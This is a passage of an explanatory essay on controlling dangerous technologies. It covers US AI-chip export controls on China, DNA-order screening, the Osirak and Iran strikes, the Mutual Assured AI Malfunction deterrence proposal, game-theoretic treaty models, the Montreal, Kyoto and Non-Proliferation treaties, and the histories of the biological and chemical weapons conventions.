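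Of three proposed laws, one would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, another would require a way to track exported chips, and the third would further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and press allies to do the same. Because they would be statutes, a president would find them harder to trade away than the current rules. But Congress would still depend on an export agency that both parties consider short of experts, according to The Business Times.

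### Did the controls buy time?

Chinese companies' behaviour is good evidence that the controls hurt them. They would have had little reason to use smugglers or rent chips in Malaysia if domestic chips had been as good and plentiful. The president of the Chinese technology company Tencent said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reports. American supporters also cite testimony that the controls have slowed China's progress in making chips.

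The equipment controls may matter more than the chip controls, because a smuggler can't easily move or maintain a machine the size of a bus. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China. Chinese manufacturers have made fairly advanced chips with older equipment, though at higher cost. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype of the most advanced type of machine but had not yet produced working chips with it.

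Huang and other critics argue that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, a protected market in which to improve its chips. Beijing's reaction to the H200 supports part of their case. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) said in March that China had approved them, but in November about 600,000 of the chips were still in Hong Kong. China was restricting them to encourage its companies to use domestic processors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

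China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls can't be the only cause of its investment. They probably increased it, because Chinese companies learned that the United States could cut off their supply, and resuming sales didn't remove that fear. The American reversals may therefore have combined the disadvantages of restricting sales and allowing them. The threat of denial encouraged China to develop substitutes, while legal sales, smuggling and renting gave it access to chips in the meantime. A steadier policy would have delayed China longer, but the delay would have been useful only if the United States had used it to make AI safer or to reach an agreement.

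### Screening DNA orders

In biology, the companies that make DNA to order are a possible chokepoint. Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA instead of making it, so a seller can check an order before shipping it. Companies that screen orders use software to compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also check that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for the DNA. If the software finds a match, a specialist reviews the order and may refuse it.

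Screening DNA orders costs the seller money and mostly benefits other people. Suppose a company has to review 2 percent of its orders by hand at $100 per review, which averages $2 per order. That is 2 percent of the price if a typical order sells for $100, but 10 percent if competition cuts the price to $20. A rival that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver sooner, and its advantage grows as DNA gets cheaper. Non-profit groups offer free screening software, but companies still have to pay people to review the orders it flags.

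Leading companies agreed on a common screening protocol in 2009 and formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The consortium itself estimates that its members have about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity for making genes. That figure overstates the protection, because someone with bad intentions would look for a seller in the other 20 percent. Some laboratories can also make DNA on their own machines.

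A legal requirement to screen would remove the disadvantage for careful companies, at least within one market. At the end of 2025, however, no law in the United States, Britain or the European Union required every seller to screen. In 2024 the US government had instead told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening that December. A European law would protect careful sellers from local competitors that don't screen, but not from foreign ones unless it also covered imports.

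### Bombing instead of refusing to sell

Once a rival has the equipment, the only way to take it away may be to destroy it. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared Iraq would use to make plutonium for weapons. Many people cite the raid as proof that a single strike can stop a nuclear programme.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources, concludes instead that the attack forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route but also triggered a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before. Saddam Hussein agreed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the main nuclear site, according to West Point's Modern War Institute. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon.

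The reactor was also poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and its foreign supplier would probably have stopped providing fuel if Iraq had tried. Iraq never got a bomb because the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections afterwards stopped the programme. The raid removed one route to a weapon but gave Iraq a stronger motive to find another, so it probably delayed the programme much less than people usually assume.

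The strikes on Iran were much larger, but their effect is harder to judge. Before Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025, international inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, fairly close to the 90 percent usually associated with weapons. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them.

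Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Inspectors could not check this because Iran stopped letting them into the damaged sites. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. More than a year later, the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or condition.

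Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026, hitting nuclear sites among other targets. In October Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. But The Business Times reports in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* that by November inspectors still couldn't locate the 440.9 kilograms or rule out that Iran had diverted some of it.

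The attacks may have set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium by years, but they also ended the monitoring that would have shown whether Iran was rebuilding in secret. Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full inspections while the United States threatens it, and it accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' authority as cover for the strikes. Even if the war ends, Iran will still have a strong reason to fear that inspectors will help its enemies choose targets.

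### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat of sabotage could prevent a dangerous AI race without any state having to carry it out. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would disrupt the project, perhaps first with covert cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, by bombing data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back.

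Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI powers are already in this situation, because data centres are vulnerable and no major power could safely let a rival gain a decisive lead. They propose that governments make the arrangement more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and letting outsiders see some of what happens inside them. The proposal requires neither a treaty nor trust between rivals, so it could survive political changes that would destroy a formal agreement.

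To sabotage a rival's AI project, a state has to know what the rival is doing. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a state would have to sabotage an AI project before it succeeded, based on an estimate of how close it was. The United States overestimated the Soviet missile force many times over, and missiles are much easier to count than AI progress is to measure. A government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, particularly if developers spread the work among many sites.

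Sabotage also has to be reliable. Suppose a state would gain 5 if its project succeeded and lose 1 if a rival stopped it. The state would go ahead unless the chance of being stopped was above 83 percent (5/6). The greater the advantage it expects from AI, the more certain the sabotage must be. The state could also make sabotage harder by protecting its data centres, keeping copies of its models elsewhere or moving the work underground, much as Iraq hid its nuclear programme after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor.

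The threat could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be an act of war, and the victim might not believe the attack would stop there. Covert sabotage is less provocative, but it may delay a project by only a few weeks, and a victim that can't identify the saboteur may retaliate against the wrong country.

A rival might also doubt that anyone would carry out the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

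## Agreements that make compliance worthwhile

Export bans and sabotage obstruct a rival that wants to go ahead. A treaty may instead change what the rival wants, if membership is worth more than staying out. No authority above states can compel them to honour a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it.

### Why voluntary agreements stay small

The economist Scott Barrett set out the theory in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Suppose 100 identical countries can each cut a harmful emission. Each cut costs the country making it 10 units and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 3. A country that acted alone would lose 7, so none does. If all 100 acted, each would gain 290.

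Now suppose some of them sign an agreement and do whatever is best for the members as a group. Each cut costs 10 and brings *k* members a total benefit of 3*k*, so they cut only if there are at least four members.

| Members | Each member's payoff if all members cut | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 3 − 10 = −1, so they don't cut | 0 |
| 4 | 3 × 4 − 10 = 2 | 0, because the other three stop cutting |
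| 5 | 3 × 5 − 10 = 5 | 12, because the other four carry on |

The stable agreement therefore has four members. A fifth country would do better to stay out, because the 96 countries outside each receive 12 without making any cuts. If each cut gave every country only 0.6, the stable agreement would have 17 members, but their cuts would do much less good. In this model, an agreement attracts many members only when it brings the world little benefit.

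### How trade restrictions can tip the balance

Members can change this result by penalising outsiders. Suppose each member restricts trade with countries that haven't joined, which costs each outsider 0.5. Staying out saves a country 7 (the cost of 10 minus its own benefit of 3), but it now also costs 0.5 for every member. Joining is worthwhile if:

0.5*k* ≥ 7, which gives *k* ≥ 14

When the agreement has exactly 14 members, a country is indifferent between joining and staying out. Each further member makes staying out less attractive, so the remaining countries should all join. With fewer than 14, members have reason to leave.

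This assumes that outsiders accept the penalty without retaliating. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, argue that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible. If each outsider retaliates against every member with restrictions that also cost 0.5, joining becomes worthwhile only after 57 of the 100 countries have joined. If there were 15 or fewer countries in total, the trade restrictions could never make joining strictly better than staying out.

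A treaty can get past the tipping point with a minimum participation rule, under which it takes effect only after enough countries have ratified it. A country then risks nothing by signing early. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this on groups of five students in Germany, who could link trade to a shared benefit or keep the two separate. In the version where trade was worth less, any single player in 20 of the groups could impose the link. All 20 groups tried it, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. In another 20 groups, the link took effect only if four players committed to it. Three-quarters of these groups tried it, and those that did succeeded. Students playing for small sums may not behave as governments would, but the experiment isolates the effect of the rule, which no historical case can do.

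### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. It banned members from trading CFCs, and products containing them, with non-members. It took effect once at least 11 parties, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that members never had to impose the ban because the threat was enough. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a study by Wagner, who found that because of the trade restriction, early members caused others to join.

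The threat alone might not have persuaded developing countries with large home markets to join. China and India stayed out in 1987 and joined only after members created the Multilateral Fund in 1990. Through the fund, rich countries cover developing countries' compliance costs, and they had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Developing countries also had ten more years to make the cuts.

The Montreal Protocol's first limits would only have halved CFC production in rich countries. But members can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed without each parliament ratifying the change. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. An agreement that begins with easy terms can therefore become more demanding, as Chayes and Chayes expected.

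The chemical industry's interests changed too. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new American regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it endorsed international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Substitutes cost more, so they could sell widely only if governments restricted the old chemicals everywhere. Barrett points out that the companies making CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements. Competition therefore gave them a reason to support the limits.

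That support has helped the protocol survive political change. In 2016 members extended it to hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that do not damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. American manufacturers backed the extension, and in 2022 the US Senate, which has approved few major environmental treaties in recent decades, accepted it by 69 votes to 27.

Every UN member has joined the protocol, and the world has phased out about 98 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. However, ozone was an unusually favourable case. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists its advantages as an easily understood danger (skin cancer), available substitutes, and benefits so large that some influential states had reason to act alone. In terms of the earlier example, a cut was worth more than 10 to those states, so they needed a treaty only to bring in the others.

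### Violations in Russia and China

Russia missed the 1996 deadline because the Soviet collapse had left its industry without the money to convert. It later stopped production in response to foreign funding and the threat of trade restrictions. The protocol's formal procedure for violations mattered less. Members had postponed writing it until they had agreed on most of the commitments, and by then the countries that feared strict enforcement would accept only a mild version.

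A more serious breach came to light in 2018, when American scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, used mainly in insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. All production for such uses should have stopped by 2010. Scientists using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found foam makers using the banned chemical because it was cheaper. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their level before the rise. Nobody has fully explained the rest of the increase, partly because few stations could detect emissions from other industrial regions.

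The Montreal Protocol relies on governments to report their own production and has no permanent inspectors. Scientists discovered illegal CFC-11 production in China because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, and even then it took about five years. The producers were companies evading Chinese law, so the Chinese government could stop them without giving up anything it valued. A government's secret weapons programme would be much harder to detect, and the government would be much harder to persuade to stop.

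### Why the Kyoto Protocol did less

The Kyoto Protocol, signed ten years after Montreal, set limits on greenhouse gases but gave countries little reason to join or comply.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out | Loss of trade in CFCs with members | No penalty |
| Developing countries | Later deadlines, with their costs paid | No required cuts |
| Duration of limits | Permanent | First set covered 2008–2012 |
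| Exceeding the limits | Possible loss of trade rights or aid | A larger cut in the next period |

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, which included a 30 percent penalty. But the country would also take part in negotiating its limit for that period, so it could demand one generous enough to cancel out the extra cut. It could also leave the agreement. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, Barrett notes that Kyoto's legal force didn't stop the United States from staying out or Canada from withdrawing when it was likely to miss its target.

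The American refusal also weakened the terms for everyone else. Canada and Japan worried about losing industry to countries without limits and insisted on generous credit for their forests before ratifying. Russia's economy had shrunk, so its emissions in 2005 were almost 29 percent below its 1990 limit and it had spare allowances to sell.

Barrett's 2008 paper showed many countries far from their Kyoto targets. All the countries that stayed in the protocol eventually complied, some by buying credits abroad. But many of the limits required little change, which makes this the kind of compliance record that Downs and colleagues warned about. By one estimate that Barrett cites, the Montreal Protocol had already reduced greenhouse gas emissions four times as much as Kyoto was meant to, because CFCs also warm the climate.

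Barrett's example of a working penalty is a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute over steel. In 2002 the United States imposed steel tariffs that the WTO ruled illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit, to start less than a year before a presidential election in which Florida might be decisive. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the deadline. Retaliation was credible because it hurt mainly the violator, whereas a country that answers excess emissions by polluting more also harms those that complied. Political change has since weakened the WTO's enforcement. The United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 there have been too few to hear an appeal.

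### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires all other members to forgo nuclear weapons. These members receive help with civilian nuclear power and some assurance that their neighbours will forgo the weapons too. Several also rely on an American promise to protect them. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up weapons programmes, and both had to consider what losing American support would mean.

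*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) argues that civilian nuclear assistance was an important factor in persuading Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in return for reactor fuel, money and security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. Russia broke its assurance in 2014 and again in 2022, so other states considering such a bargain have reason to doubt promises that only take effect after they have disarmed.

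The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance through safeguards. Each non-nuclear member declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much fresh material within about a month.

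Inspectors originally worked mainly at sites that states had declared. After Iraq's secret nuclear programme exposed the weakness of this approach, the agency drew up the additional protocol, a voluntary agreement first offered in 1997. States that join must report on related activities, such as uranium mining and centrifuge manufacture, and let inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but Brazil and Egypt have long refused. Iran applied it for some years and stopped in 2021.

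The IAEA can't punish countries itself, but its 35-member board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which may then impose sanctions (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The Council sanctioned Iran after an opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the sanctions helped lead to the 2015 nuclear deal. However, any of the five recognised nuclear states can veto a new resolution. When the earlier UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 under a procedure designed to avoid a veto, Russia and China refused to recognise them.

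### How much credit the treaty deserves

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do, although Stafford and Trager put the number able to build them at about 40. No country has managed to build the bomb while under the treaty and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*

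States choose whether to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so its members may simply be the ones that didn't want nuclear weapons. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then comparing members with similar non-members in a given year. They put the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

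Taken literally, this means membership reduced the probability by more than 80 percent. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, only 6 had linked the treaty to less proliferation, while the others had mixed or insignificant results. Fuhrmann and Lupu's method is better, but it can match countries only on what researchers can observe, and a government that wants the bomb has good reason to hide its intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that unmeasured differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result, but smaller ones could still have exaggerated it.

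Political change is a reason to think some of the effect is real. A government may join the treaty sincerely, and a later one may want the bomb. The new government would have to deceive inspectors or expel them, and expelling them would warn its enemies years before it had a weapon. The treaty then restrains a country that wants nuclear weapons, even though it didn't want them when it joined.

Other explanations give the treaty a smaller role. The historian Francis Gavin argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that the United States worked hard to stop other countries, including its allies, from getting the bomb, using security guarantees, sanctions and threats of force as well as treaties. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) describes the system as collusion between great powers, which preferred to keep the advantage of nuclear weapons to themselves.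 Low demand probably matters too, since most countries have never seriously tried to build a bomb.

These explanations partly overlap, because a great power can use the treaty's inspections to decide whom to threaten. But if Gavin is right, the main danger to restraint is that Washington loses interest in protecting and restraining its allies, whereas if Coe and Vaynman are right, it is that the great powers stop cooperating. The Quincy Institute similarly argues that non-proliferation works better when the superpowers act as partners.

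### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 while seeking Soviet reactors. In 1992, inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty the following year, then suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the Clinton administration, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

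The reactors fell far behind schedule. In October 2002 the Bush administration accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the United States and its partners soon stopped delivering the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the treaty in January 2003. Members must give three months' notice before leaving, but North Korea claimed that it had already served all but one day of this in 1993. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

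Safeguards revealed in 1992 that North Korea had made a false declaration, but the other members later couldn't make staying in the treaty worth more to it than leaving. North Korea could shell Seoul in response to an attack, and China, its main trading partner, didn't want it to collapse. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. In terms of Barrett's model, the penalty for leaving was too small because China, the country best placed to impose it, would have suffered too.

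### The 2026 review conference

Members meet about every five years to review the NPT. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May after four weeks of talks in New York. It was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called this "disastrous".

Iran was the main obstacle. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had also cut concerns about North Korea's programme and a call for a successor to New START from the draft, but the weakened text still failed.

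*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) notes that a single regional dispute also blocked agreement at both the 2015 and 2022 conferences, and concludes that these conferences shouldn't focus on such disputes. The 2026 conference's failure to agree on a final document didn't change members' obligations, which don't depend on one. The attacks on Iran may do more damage to the treaty's bargain. A state that accepts inspections expects them to protect it from suspicion, and Iran can now claim that it was bombed despite accepting them. Its critics reply that the IAEA's board had found Iran in violation of its safeguards agreement. Six months after the conference, *The fault lines that persist* (Khotcholava, 2026) still described divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and civilian nuclear technology.

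### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager ask whether a bargain like the NPT could restrain a race to develop other technologies, especially advanced AI. In their model, a leader and a laggard make discoveries at unpredictable times, and some discoveries cause accidents that harm both. The leader offers to share some of its tested discoveries if the laggard stays out of the most dangerous research.

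The leader could offer money instead, but its promise to keep paying wouldn't be credible. Suppose the leader would lose 100 if the laggard overtook it. If the laggard has a 20 percent chance of doing so, the leader should be willing to pay up to 20 to prevent it. Once the laggard stops work and its chance falls to 2 percent, the leader will pay only 2. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single payment in advance also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

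Sharing knowledge avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. It also partly protects the bargain from political change in the leading country, since a new government would face the same threat of a renewed race. The parties don't need to monitor each other perfectly.

Whether the bargain works depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If early advances bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind can be persuaded to stay out. If early advances are valuable and the prize for finishing first is large, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. In some cases the gap must be neither too large nor too small.

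Real technologies may not divide as neatly as the model requires, as India's 1974 test showed. Some researchers believe civilian nuclear assistance has spread weapons technology. The problem could be worse for AI, where an advance that improves commercial software may also improve cyber weapons. An AI leader would need something useful to share that didn't bring its rival much closer to the system both were trying to avoid.

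### What 224 studies of treaties found

Individual cases can't show how often treaties work. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of the question. Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* describes how they searched about 24,000 records, found 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries, and combined the results of the 82 that were detailed enough.

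Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their members intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Outside trade and finance, enforcement through measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion was the only design choice linked to better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

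The success of trade treaties fits Barrett and Dannenberg's theory. Trade takes place between pairs of countries, so each can punish the other for cheating by withdrawing its own concessions. Climate treaties lack this option because nobody can withhold a stable climate from one country alone.

The review provides much weaker evidence about security treaties. It leaves out all bilateral agreements, including SALT, the INF Treaty and New START. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that treaties without a measurable effect may have failed or may lack rigorous studies. To compare different outcomes, they converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. An effect of 10 with a standard error of 10 scores 1, while an effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.25 scores 4. Few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, so even a treaty that prevented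 several attempts could score poorly.

The finding on enforcement comes from all five of the less successful fields combined, so it may not hold for security alone. States also choose which treaties to enforce, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply. The result for transparency also doesn't mean that arms control can do without inspections. The European Union could retaliate against American steel tariffs because Washington had announced them, but states have to discover a secret weapons programme before they can punish it.

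## Biological, chemical and nuclear-test bans

States have dealt with this problem of discovery differently in three global bans. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has sensors all over the world but isn't in force, so nobody can demand an inspection under it.

| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
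|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1972 | 1993 | 1996 |
| In force | Since 1975 | Since 1997 | No |
| Checks | None | Declarations and inspections | Sensors, with inspections only after entry into force |
| Best-known breaches | Soviet programme | Syrian attacks, Novichok poisonings | None proven against a signatory |

### The Soviet biological programme

President Nixon gave up the American biological arsenal in November 1969. His advisers thought a country with nuclear weapons had little use for biological ones, and they didn't want poorer countries to copy a cheap weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans making or keeping biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Compliance is hard to check because the same fermenter can grow anthrax for a weapon or bacteria for a vaccine. A member that suspects another of a violation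 can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soon after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation that developed weapons alongside the army's own laboratories. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people, including many support staff. Nobody has been able to confirm that number. By his account, a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax within months of an order to mobilise.

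In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The United States publicly questioned this explanation in 1980, but several respected scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples, which showed that victims had inhaled the spores. After the Soviet collapse, Meselson led a team to the city to find out where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound, and that animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Meselson and colleagues estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the deaths, though other estimates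 are much higher.

Even after dozens of deaths in a large city, other governments couldn't prove a violation until people from inside the programme gave them proof. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. Britain and the United States used Pasechnik's information to press Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992 and ordered it to end, but Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

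Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues didn't believe Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans were hiding their own programme. Nixon had disarmed without inspections, so Soviet officials who expected cheating had nothing to show them they were wrong. The Soviet Union might have cheated anyway, since Biopreparat gave its managers money and status. But inspections could have weakened the best argument for cheating, which was that the Americans were doing it too.

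### How the inspection plan failed

After these revelations, members started negotiating a protocol to add inspections. By early 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept short visits to them and admit investigators if another member suspected a violation.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, six months after George W. Bush became president. His officials argued that the visits would miss a determined cheat and would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists export controls as another dispute. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western restrictions on biological equipment, but the exporting countries would not accept this.

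The change of president contributed to the protocol's failure, but the American objection also had some merit. The transparency–security trade-off is particularly bad here, because a visit to a declared vaccine plant reveals a lot about the plant but very little about whether the state has a secret laboratory elsewhere. Supporters replied that a state would find it much harder to hide a programme the size of Biopreparat if it had to explain its declared sites and might have to admit investigators. They were probably right about large programmes, but a small one could still have gone undetected.

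The Biological Weapons Convention's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, had three permanent staff for most of its existence and gained a fourth after 2022. It collects voluntary reports and organises meetings, but has no authority to investigate anyone.

Members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus. Russia and Iran have objected in recent sessions, and Russia's procedural objections cut the members' annual meeting in December 2025 to a single day, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). At that meeting, American officials promoted President Trump's proposal to use AI to verify compliance with the convention, though they had not settled many of its details.

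By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report of the Biological Weapons Convention working group, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They had one session left, from 7 to 11 December. The talks were further from success than the percentage suggests, because any state can withdraw its agreement until everyone adopts the whole report, and the remaining text covered old disputes about trade restrictions and consensus.

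Even if delegates adopted the draft, it would only set up another group to keep discussing verification, and they were still arguing about whether that group could consider legally binding measures. Failure could be worse than a delay, because many governments might refuse to spend another four years on the same process. CBW Events reports that some delegates were already wondering whether to work instead through the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

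### Destroying the chemical stockpiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces it with about 500 staff. Members declare their weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors watch the destruction and visit civilian chemical plants to check that nobody is diverting ingredients.

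Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia had the most, about 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared chemical munitions in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, which completed the destruction of all declared stocks worldwide.

Both had missed the final deadline of 2012, the United States by more than eleven years. The other members tolerated the delays because they had innocent causes, such as cost and local opposition to incinerators, and because inspectors could confirm that the work was continuing. This is how Chayes and Chayes think treaties should deal with late compliance. Without inspectors, an American government still holding thousands of tonnes of gas after the deadline would have appeared to be cheating.

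The inspectors verified the destruction of what states had declared, and the convention's worst failures have involved weapons that states hid.

### Syria and the Novichok poisonings

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The United States put the death toll at more than 1,400, while other estimates were in the hundreds. Syria was not then a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. President Obama threatened air strikes. Under an agreement between the United States and Russia, Syria joined the convention within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international operation had removed them from the country by June 2014.

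But Syria had not declared everything. Its forces dropped chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that members may own but not use as a weapon. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN and OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

In 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify who was behind chemical attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. They could do this because the OPCW can decide by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, whereas one objector can block everything in the biological talks. The suspension was a mild penalty, and President Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The new government invited inspectors in, and the OPCW has since estimated that more than 100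 sites may have been involved in the chemical programme, far more than Assad had declared.

Even so, the 2013 agreement removed most of the known stockpile during a civil war. Later attacks were generally much smaller than the one near Damascus.

The other major breach involved tiny quantities. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after contact with the same poison. In August 2020 someone used a similar agent on the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the substance in both cases. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the first attack, and Russia denies involvement in both.

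The OPCW confirmed the destruction of Russia's entire declared stockpile, about 40,000 tonnes, some five months before the Salisbury attack. Inspectors can verify destruction on that scale, but they could miss the few milligrams needed for an assassination. In 2019 OPCW members, including Russia, added Novichoks to the list of chemicals they must declare.

### The inspection nobody requests

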